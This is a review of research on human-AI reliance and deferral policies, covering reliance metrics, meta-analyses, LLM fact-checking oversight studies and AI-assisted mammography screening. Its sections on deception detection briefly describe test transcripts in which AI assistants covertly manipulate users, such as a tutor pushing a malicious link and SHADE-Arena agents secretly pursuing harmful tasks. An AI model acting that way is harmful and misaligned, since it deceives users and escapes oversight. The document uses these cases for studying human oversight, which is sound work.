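A change in design often improves one measure and worsens the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only highlighted features (99% confidence interval). But RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation (95% confidence interval). People followed more of both correct and incorrect advice, and the intervals are too wide to show whether they gained overall.

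Both measures require people to answer before they see the advice, and answering first may change how they use it. Researchers also disagree about what to call the results. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, one scheme labels a switch from a wrong answer to right advice "appropriate reliance", and another labels it "beneficial over-reliance". Comparing results from two studies therefore requires first checking how each one defines its terms.

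A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at spotting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations seem to have made people follow advice more in general, which raises the score when most advice is right.

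Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with it.

### When following more advice helps

Following a model's advice more often can make decisions better or worse. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions and a person who follows 7 of its 10 recommendations. Her accuracy depends on which three she overrides.

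| Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 60% |
| 0 | 3 | 40% |

If she followed all ten recommendations, her accuracy would change to 70% in every row, falling 30 points in the top row and rising 30 points in the bottom one.

If she can't tell right advice from wrong, following more of it helps whenever the model is better than chance. Let p be the model's accuracy and A the share of recommendations she follows. Her expected accuracy is then

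A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

With p = 0.70, she is right 50% of the time if she follows half the recommendations and 66% if she follows 90%. A new display could produce this 16-point gain by leading her to follow more recommendations, without improving her judgment, and she would still do worse than the model alone.

A person who overrides too many of a model's recommendations cannot be more accurate than the model. If the model is right 90% of the time and she overrides more than 20% of its recommendations, most of her overrides must be mistakes, because only 10% of the recommendations are wrong. To beat a model with accuracy p, she has to follow more than 2p − 1 of its recommendations, which is 72% in the worked example.

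Schoeffer and colleagues applied this reasoning to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan. People followed 85.9% of the recommendations of a model that was right 67.4% of the time, and their final accuracy was 61.5%. They therefore correctly overrode the model in 4.1% of cases and wrongly overrode it in 10.0%. Their choices of when to override were no better than chance, since overriding a random 14.1% of recommendations would give an expected accuracy of 0.859 × 0.674 + 0.141 × 0.326 = 62.5%.

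Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a quality score that runs from 0, the worst accuracy possible at a given rate of following advice, to 1, the best. People in the experiment by Liu and colleagues scored 0.29, and people given no explanations in another study scored 0.53. Schoeffer and colleagues' claim that the score allows comparisons between studies whose models differ in accuracy is doubtful. When people follow advice more often than the model is right, as they did in both studies, the score equals the share of overrides that are correct. Random overriding would then score 1 minus the model's accuracy, or 0.33 in the first study and 0.43 in the second, where the model was less accurate. Part of the difference in scores therefore comes from the models.

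### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two reasons why a person falls short of the best possible result. She may follow the model too often or too rarely, or she may follow it about as often as she should but on the wrong cases. They measure both problems by how much they reduce the payoff, such as the number of right answers, because following the model too often or too rarely changes the payoff little when the person and the model are about equally good.

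The framework compares her actual payoff with three others.

- The rational baseline is the payoff from always using whichever party is better on average.
- The rational benchmark is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks one.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the payoff of the same ideal decision-maker if she must follow the model in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.

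The benchmark minus the baseline is the most that choosing well could add. Dividing by this amount gives the two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual payoff) / (benchmark − baseline)

To apply this to the worked example, suppose that the 225 disagreements fall into the three confidence bands as follows, and that confidence is the only information about whether the model or the person is more likely to be right.

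| Model confidence | Disagreements | Only model right | Only person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| 0.60 | 55 | 20 | 35 |

1. The baseline is the model's 860 right answers.
2. An ideal decision-maker follows the model in the top two bands and the person in the last, which gives a benchmark of 875. She follows the model in 170 of the 225 disagreements, or 76%.
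3. Suppose a real person follows the model in 180 disagreements (80%) and ends with 863 right answers.
4. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the model 180 times would add 10 cases from the last band. Each costs 15 / 55 of a right answer on average, so the mis-reliant benchmark is about 872.3.
5. The reliance loss is (875 − 872.3) / 15, or 18%. The discrimination loss is (872.3 − 863) / 15, or 62%. The person captures the other 20% of the possible gain.

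This person relies on the model slightly too much, but persuading her to trust it less would recover at most 2.7 right answers. She would gain more from help recognising when the model is likely to be wrong.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the law school logic questions from Bansal and colleagues' explanation experiments. People beat the rational baseline in every condition but captured only a small part of the possible gain. People followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

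The split between reliance loss and discrimination loss depends heavily on how researchers estimate the benchmark. If every case is unique, as with written questions, the data can't show how often the model is right on identical cases. An analyst who treats each case as its own category in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers. In the worked example, the benchmark would then be the oracle ceiling of 945, and the mis-reliant benchmark would be 905, because she would have to accept 40 wrong recommendations. The same person's reliance loss would rise from 18% to 47%, and her discrimination loss would fall from 62% to 49%.

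Guo and colleagues used this kind of benchmark for their main results. They also estimated a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases, checked it on held-out data to avoid overfitting, and reached the same conclusions. Readers cannot judge the split if a researcher reports only one of the two benchmarks.

In their reanalysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the AI was nearly always the better choice. No display could have produced much complementarity, so the experiment was a poor test of it. They also reanalyzed a study of re-arrest predictions by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall rate of reliance closer to the ideal without helping them judge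 in which cases to rely on the AI.

### Faults in study design

Choosing a threshold on the test cases tends to overstate the gain, which was the weakness of the farmland experiment by Fumera and colleagues. A rule with a separate setting for each of the 1,000 cases in the worked example would reach the full 94.5% on those cases but be useless on a new one. Choosing the rule on one set of cases and testing it on another avoids this problem.

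Simulated people make a method look better when their mistakes are easy to learn, as in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier. Using real people's recorded answers is more realistic but doesn't show how they would react to the model's advice.

Many experiments include far more wrong advice than a real model would give, because researchers need enough of it to measure overreliance. This can change whether people who see the advice do better or worse than the model alone. Suppose people follow 90% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones on yes-or-no questions. If the model is right half the time, they score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%, which is 15 points better than the model. If it is right 90% of the time, the same behaviour gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%, which is 5 points worse. Researchers should report the two rates separately so that readers can recalculate accuracy for a realistic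 model. The recalculated figure may still be off, because people may be less careful with a model that is rarely wrong.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much time people spend. The threshold policy needs 10 reviews for each right answer it adds to the model's total. A policy that has the person answer every case, then compares her confidence with the model's, might add 25 right answers, but it would need 1,000 reviews, or 40 for each answer added. Vaccaro and colleagues urge researchers to report completion time and financial cost alongside accuracy.

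They also point out that a few rare errors can matter more than many common ones. The bank in the earlier fraud example loses 10 by missing a fraud and 1 by blocking an honest payment. If the model misses 10 frauds and blocks 130 honest payments, it makes 140 errors and costs the bank 230. A policy that misses 15 frauds and blocks 110 honest payments makes 125 errors but costs 260. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest replacing accuracy with an F-score that can penalise following wrong advice more than overriding right advice. That wouldn't solve the bank's problem, because wrong advice can lead to either a missed fraud or a blocked payment.

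Small tests often can't detect realistic gains. The threshold policy differs from the model alone only in the 55 disagreements in the last band, where the person is right 35 times and the model 20. If the two were equally good there, a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time. A researcher would need about 2,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the 1.5-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. If the policy and the model alone were tested on different cases, they would need about 8,000 cases each. Both figures are for independent answers, so a study with many answers from a few people would need more cases.

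Small samples can also produce complementarity by luck. In the ten-question example, a person who picks at random which seven recommendations to follow has an 18.3% chance of beating the model. With 100 questions, if the model is right on 60 and the person follows 95 recommendations chosen at random, the chance is still about 31%.

### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They put the comparisons on a common scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium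 one.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better party, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better party, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Against the better party, people better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
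| Against the better party, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular system. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, analyzed separately, showed no clear loss or gain compared with the better of the two alone.

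Whether the person or the AI performed better alone mattered most. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it. But part of the pattern would appear even if people's judgment were equally good in both situations, because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for people to catch and more right answers for them to override by mistake.

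These results mostly concern policies that people apply, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they show little about rules that a system applies.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback about the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with feedback. Among conditions with explanations, the average was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

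This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 24 comparisons had both feedback and explanations, and their interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do this.

Newer models haven't removed the overall loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them not in the earlier analysis. People did better with an AI than alone (0.53), but the two together again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20. Studies that divided the work between people and the AI had better results, but they may have differed in other ways.

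AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 83% of the decisions on which full papers to include. A larger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show whether people improved with an AI, but not whether the AI would have done better alone.

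## Tests on checking the output of language models

Jain and colleagues tested their fact-checking policy on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label counted as the right answer.

The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, kept the correctly formatted outputs (about 33 on average) and used the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of those outputs that gave this verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.

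The raters were 475 online workers with no special training in fact-checking. An average of about 5.5 workers rated each sentence, without seeing the model's output. When the confidence for a sentence was 0.62 or below, the policy deferred to the majority of the human raters. The first row of the table can be calculated from the published totals.

| Model confidence | Sentences | Model right | Human majority right |
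|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Deferring the 280 sentences raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct answers. Coverage was 85%, and both figures are close to those of the worked example. An appendix gives the overall accuracy of the human majority as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but both are below the model's accuracy.

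At 5.5 ratings per sentence, the 280 deferred sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, or 51 for each extra right answer. The workers completed about 25 ratings an hour, so each extra right answer took roughly two hours of their time.

Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same 1,918 sentences, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The bias may be small, since the rule has only one adjustable number and a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone. Later raters reached 90.3% with the same threshold, but this checks only the human part of the result, because they too would have benefited if the model happened to do unusually badly on those 280 sentences.

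### What to show people on deferred cases

The researchers then tested whether the model could still help raters with the cases where its confidence was low. They divided the raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the model's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 deferred sentences.

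| What raters saw | All | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Opposing arguments from the model | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much better when the model was right and much worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Adding the model's confidence didn't prevent this overreliance. Showing the verdict and confidence without the reasoning also made raters significantly less accurate when the model was wrong. With the verdict alone, the drop could have been due to chance.

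Selected evidence (short quotes with links to their sources) was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It gave raters something to check without telling them what to conclude. The quotes may also have been sound in many cases where the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

This result may be due to chance. The p-value for evidence was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine forms of help with the unaided group. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.023 or lower would be about 19%. Evidence did no detectable harm when the model was wrong, but a loss of a few percentage points is still consistent with the data.

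Every form of help also made raters slower. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Unlike in the maze experiments described earlier, the bonus didn't reduce overreliance.

### How much evidence added to the policy

These groups produced too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers ran the evidence condition again with 264 raters. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the deferred sentences, and their majority was right on 84.5%. With the majority verdicts, the policy's accuracy rose to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the unaided raters of the first wave.

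That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evidence, because the new wave was open to everyone who had taken part before. Many of its raters may have had practice that the first wave's raters lacked. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could partly explain the high accuracy. In a final wave with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave.

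| Wave | What raters saw | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 89.3% |
| Repeat of the evidence test | Search results and evidence | 91.3% |
| Final | Nothing | 90.3% |
| Final | Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Final | Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Final | The same, with confidence | 88.9% |

Practised raters working without any help closed half of the two-point gap between 89.3% and 91.3%. Practice may have caused more or less than half of the difference, though. The final wave had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, which probably weakened its majority votes, but its raters may also have had more practice than those in the evidence wave. In the only comparison of majority votes within a single wave, the benefit of evidence was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

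Once individuals had practised, some help made them less accurate. On the deferred sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time unaided and 70.0% of the time when they saw the model's full output with its confidence. A designer who tests a display on new raters should therefore test it again once those raters have experience.

Routing was still more accurate than the model alone in every row of the table. Without routing, even raters who had help were less accurate than the model over all 1,918 sentences, because the model was very accurate where its confidence was high.

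### Four rules on a wider set of questions

Xu and colleagues tested oversight of more than fact-checking, using 1,886 questions from nine sources that covered knowledge, factuality, reasoning, long documents and the detection of deception. They left one source out of the routing tests because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. Of the remaining 1,586 questions, they used 634 to recalibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and 952 to measure accuracy. Using separate questions for these two steps avoids the main weakness in how the fact-checking study chose its threshold.

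GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times. Its final answer was the most common one, and its confidence was the average confidence stated in the responses that gave that answer. The researchers combined three people's answers to each question in the same way, then recalibrated both confidences with isotonic regression and tried four rules.

1. **One threshold:** accept the model's answer if its confidence is at least T, and otherwise defer.
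2. **Two thresholds:** defer only if the model's confidence is below one threshold and the people's confidence is above another.
3. **Threshold plus comparison:** accept if the model's confidence is at least T or is higher than the people's, and otherwise defer.
4. **Comparison:** accept if the model's confidence is higher than the people's, and otherwise defer.

The second and third rules let people overrule the model only when it is unsure and they are confident enough. Both rules require people's answers only where the model's confidence is below its threshold, unlike the comparison rule, which the researchers tested only on the questions where the model was least confident.

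| On 952 test questions | Right |
|---|---|
| People (majority) | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| One threshold | 69.2% |
| Two thresholds | 69.3% |
| Threshold plus comparison | 69.3% |
| Oracle ceiling | 77.8% |

The best rules gained 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9, which amounts to four questions. Three called for a web search and one was on graduate-level science. All the rules accepted the model's answer on roughly 93% to 99% of questions, so they had little chance to do better or worse than the model.

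Xu and colleagues estimate that if the true gain were 0.4 points, a study like theirs would find a significant result only 5.4% of the time (its statistical power), barely more often than the 5% expected if there were no gain. They had planned for 1,500 questions, based on the larger effect in the fact-checking study, but the test set was smaller because they needed 40% of the questions for calibration. The result therefore can't show whether the rules help slightly, have no effect or do slight harm.

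### Help on the least confident questions

The researchers also selected the questions from each source on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, and 122 of these were in the test set. They collected new answers to the selected questions with two kinds of help.

In top-2 assistance, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In subtask delegation, the model split a question into smaller ones, answered them and asked people for input wherever its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined its answers and their input into a final answer. The table shows accuracy by majority vote. The model alone answered 37.7% of the questions correctly.

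| | No help | Top-2 | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, or people with the model's help | 35.2% | 38.5% | 29.5% |
| One threshold | 40.2% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Two thresholds | 36.1% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Threshold plus comparison | 41.8% | 41.0% | 39.7% |
| Oracle ceiling | 53.3% | 51.6% | 52.5% |

The highest score, 41.8%, came from people who had no help. They got only five more questions right than the model alone, and none of the differences were significant when answers were combined by majority vote. When the researchers analysed each person's answers separately, the policies did significantly better than the model, but the raw gains were at most two points.

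Top-2 assistance raised the accuracy of individual answers from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly by leading people to right answers the model already had. People's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion from the model in 61% of the cases where it was wrong, which Xu and colleagues call overreliance. It would not count as overreliance under the definition in the fact-checking study, because people were no less accurate on those questions than without help.

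Delegation worked best on questions that split into separate lookups, such as finding a politician who took up a post in the year of another event. On 20 questions that needed a web search, accuracy was 55% with delegation, 45% for unaided people and 30% for the model alone. Delegation also raised accuracy on long reading passages from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people answered almost none of the subtasks for those passages, and the model alone also scored 62.5%.

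Delegation gave the wrong answer on all 17 questions about deception. People had to say whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, but the model wrote subtasks about the topic of the conversation. In one case, an AI tutor discussing gardening with a user tried to get them to click on a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor's behaviour.

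### Confidence fails on deception

Knowing when to defer would matter most in cases of deception. But across 306 transcripts, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, and none of the 39 ways of computing or recalibrating it did noticeably better.

In one set of conversations, where an AI secretly tried to get users to do something unsafe, people judged 83.3% correctly and the model 81.7%. People tended to catch social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. A rule based on the type of threat might therefore work where one based on the model's confidence fails, but the researchers found this pattern by reading a small number of disagreements and didn't test such a rule.

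The labels may explain part of the failure. One set of transcripts came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which an AI agent does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. Xu and colleagues labeled a transcript deceptive only if the agent completed the harmful task. An agent that tried and failed could therefore be labeled innocent, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. The model was right on only 59.4% of these transcripts despite high confidence, but some of its apparent errors may have been reasonable judgments.

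### Why fact-checking gained more

The two studies differ most in how accurate people were compared with the model when its confidence was low. In the fact-checking study, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the model on the deferred sentences. In the other study, they were 2.5 points less accurate than the model on the 122 low-confidence questions, so deferring all of them would have lowered accuracy.

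One reason is that a fact-checking verdict is either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so a person who sees that the model's verdict is wrong also knows the right one. On a free-text question or one with ten options, the person still has to find the answer. Many of the wider set's questions also required expert knowledge. People and the model both scored below 20% on the hardest source, and the model's low confidence there mostly identified questions that nobody in the study could answer.

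The results also depend on the raters and the model. The raters were all lay workers recruited online, and specialists might have done much better on the science questions. GPT-5-mini is a small model, and others may make different mistakes or state their confidence more reliably. GPT-5-mini may also have been trained on some of the public questions. The researchers also found that they had broken ties inconsistently on 14 questions, which affected the selection of low-confidence questions.

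The results are closer on the most similar questions than they are overall. On the 180 questions that required a web search, GPT-5-mini scored 86.7% and the best policies scored 88.3%, a gain of 1.6 points, or three questions. The fact-checking policy also gained 1.6 points, over a model that was right 87.7% of the time. A gain of three questions is too small to confirm the earlier result, but it suggests that much of the overall difference comes from the task.

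### A newer test with stronger human raters

People were on average 19 points less accurate than GPT-5-mini, so there was little reason to defer to them. The gap was much smaller in the October 2026 study by Shi and colleagues, where committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the safety-related items and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The oracle ceiling was 78.0%.

The researchers fitted their rules on one part of the data and tested them on another, which included two sources not used for fitting. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, recalibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination by its test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than using the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

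The comparison is demanding because the better party can change between datasets, and a designer may not know in advance which it is. The researchers also fitted each rule to all the training datasets together, so a single threshold had to work for very different tasks. Some combinations gained, but the average shows that narrowing the gap between people and the model isn't enough. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. Methods based on the internal activity of a smaller open model didn't consistently improve accuracy either.

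Help from the models made people's answers more like the models' own. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, without seeing its confidence. In another, Gemini split the task into subtasks that people reviewed or completed. The table shows how often the committees were right when the model they were paired with was wrong.

| | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
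| Three possible answers, Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks, Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, because people did better where the models were right. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss that people had lost more than a third of their ability to correct the model. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its three answers was right, people who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another.

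Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the changes. The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the comparison models could on two of the datasets. This may explain much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on one set of factual questions when people saw Sonnet's possible answers, and some of the lost corrections.

The most promising form of help in the fact-checking study was evidence without a verdict, which neither of the two broader studies tested. Shi and colleagues recommend testing it next, particularly on answers the model gets wrong with high confidence, because a confidence threshold would never send those to a person. A test by a separate group would also be valuable, because Rishub Jain was a lead author of the fact-checking study and the corresponding author of the other two.

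## Tests in cancer screening

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In Germany, they read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests. This takes a lot of reading, mostly of normal scans, and many countries are short of radiologists.

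An AI system can score each scan for how suspicious it looks. As in the earlier fraud example, the score needs two thresholds, one for a confident "healthy" and one for a confident "cancer". A screening programme can use the score before anyone reads the scan, to decide who reads it, or after a radiologist has cleared it, to prompt a second look.

Overall accuracy is misleading in cancer screening because so few women have the disease. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a test that calls everyone healthy is right 99.4% of the time. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of cancers found, and specificity, the share of healthy women cleared.

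### Decision referral

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed decision referral, a policy for one of the two readers. The model classifies scans that score below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and the radiologist decides the rest without seeing the model's output. Scans the model classifies as suspicious still go to the consensus conference.

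The researchers simulated this policy on past German scans. In the main version, they set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper one so that 98% of healthy scans scored below it. They then tested the policy on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans from two sites that had supplied no training data, weighting the results to match the mix of cases in real screening.

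| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans correctly settled as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral (97%, 98%) | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral (95%, 99%) | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral (99%, 95%) | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model alone was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the main version of the policy was better than either. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, this version would find about 1.6 more cancers than one radiologist and wrongly flag about 100 fewer healthy women.

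The version in the last row would find 2.1 more cancers than the main version but wrongly flag about 330 more women. It is the better choice only if missing a cancer is more than about 150 times as bad as sending a healthy woman's scan to the consensus conference.

The simulation assumes that radiologists would accept the model's recommendation on every confident case. It includes only cancers that at least one of the two original readers had found, so the model could get no credit for detecting a cancer that both had missed. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, so the radiologist's 87.2% may correspond to about 61% of all cancers. Vara, the company that developed the model, funded the study.

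### CoDoC

Decision referral sets its thresholds from the model's performance alone. CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues introduced in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, also accounts for where clinicians make mistakes. It is a form of learning to defer that works with a finished model.

1. For a set of past cases, it takes the model's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
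2. It compares how accurate the model and the clinicians are at different scores.
3. It defers in the regions of the score where the clinicians do better, and accepts the model's answer elsewhere.
4. For a new scan, it needs only the model's score to choose between them.

CoDoC does not need the image or access to the model's inner workings, so a hospital could use it with a commercial system whose maker keeps those workings secret.

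An invented example with 10,000 women and 60 cancers shows how the regions arise. The model's output is "cancer" when its score is at least 0.6.

| Score | Women | Cancers | Model: missed / false alarms | Clinicians: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 7,000 | 2 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 150 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 2,500 | 10 | 10 / 0 | 3 / 170 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 400 | 18 | 0 / 382 | 4 / 60 |
| 0.9 or above | 100 | 30 | 0 / 70 | 4 / 30 |

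Suppose a missed cancer is as bad as 50 false alarms. In the second row, the model's errors are equivalent to 10 × 50 = 500 false alarms and the clinicians' to 3 × 50 + 170 = 320, so the policy should defer. By the same calculation, it should defer in the third row and accept in the first and last. Clinicians then read only 2,900 scans, and the policy misses 9 cancers and raises 300 false alarms, compared with 12 and 410 for clinicians alone.

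The accept and defer regions depend on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. If a missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms, the policy should defer only in the third row. If it counts as much as 200, the policy should defer in the first two rows and accept in the last two, where the model misses no cancers.

On past data from a UK screening programme, CoDoC had 25% fewer false positives than two readers with arbitration, at the same false-negative rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Two readers with arbitration are a harder baseline to beat than the single radiologist in the decision-referral study, because the second reader and the arbitration had already corrected some of the first reader's mistakes. CoDoC's policy is much closer to full acceptance than those in the field studies below, since no clinician would see the accepted cases.

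But CoDoC didn't affect anyone's care in this test. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call their test setting hypothetical in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. The clinicians' decisions were already on record, so the test can't show how they would read scans if they received only the harder ones. Like any rule based only on the model's score, CoDoC can't distinguish between two scans with the same score.

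Regions learned from past scores may not suit new scores either. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes running Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

### PRAIM

The PRAIM study used decision referral in routine screening at 12 German sites, but people still made every decision. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data on 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara's system used the two thresholds as follows.

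- **Low score:** the scan appears in the radiologist's worklist with a "normal" tag. This applied to 56.7% of scans.
- **High score:** the radiologist reads the scan without help. If she passes it as unsuspicious, an alert appears and marks the suspicious area, and she can change her decision or keep it. About 1.5% of scans scored this high.
- **In between:** the system shows nothing.

Two radiologists still read every scan, including those tagged normal. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI software, and for most of them only one did.

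In this group, the alert went off on 2,233 scans that radiologists had judged normal. They changed their decision on 1,077 of these, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group. The other reader might have caught some of these cancers without the alert, although Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed them.

The comparison between the groups is less certain because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan and could see the normal tag before choosing. Some used it to read the normal-tagged scans, then switched to their usual software, which had better tools for examining suspicious scans. As a result, 59.4% of scans in the AI group had a low score, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

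To correct for this, the researchers used each scan's tag and the team that read it to estimate the scan's chance of being in the AI group. They then gave the most weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
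| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and its recall rate was about the same. Before adjustment, its recall rate was 16% higher. Differences between reading teams probably explain most of the change in the recall result.

The researchers changed their planned analysis after learning how radiologists were using the software. They found no sign of remaining bias in their checks, including one with a placebo in place of the AI. But the main correction used only the tag and the reading team, so some bias could remain if radiologists also switched software because a particular scan looked difficult.

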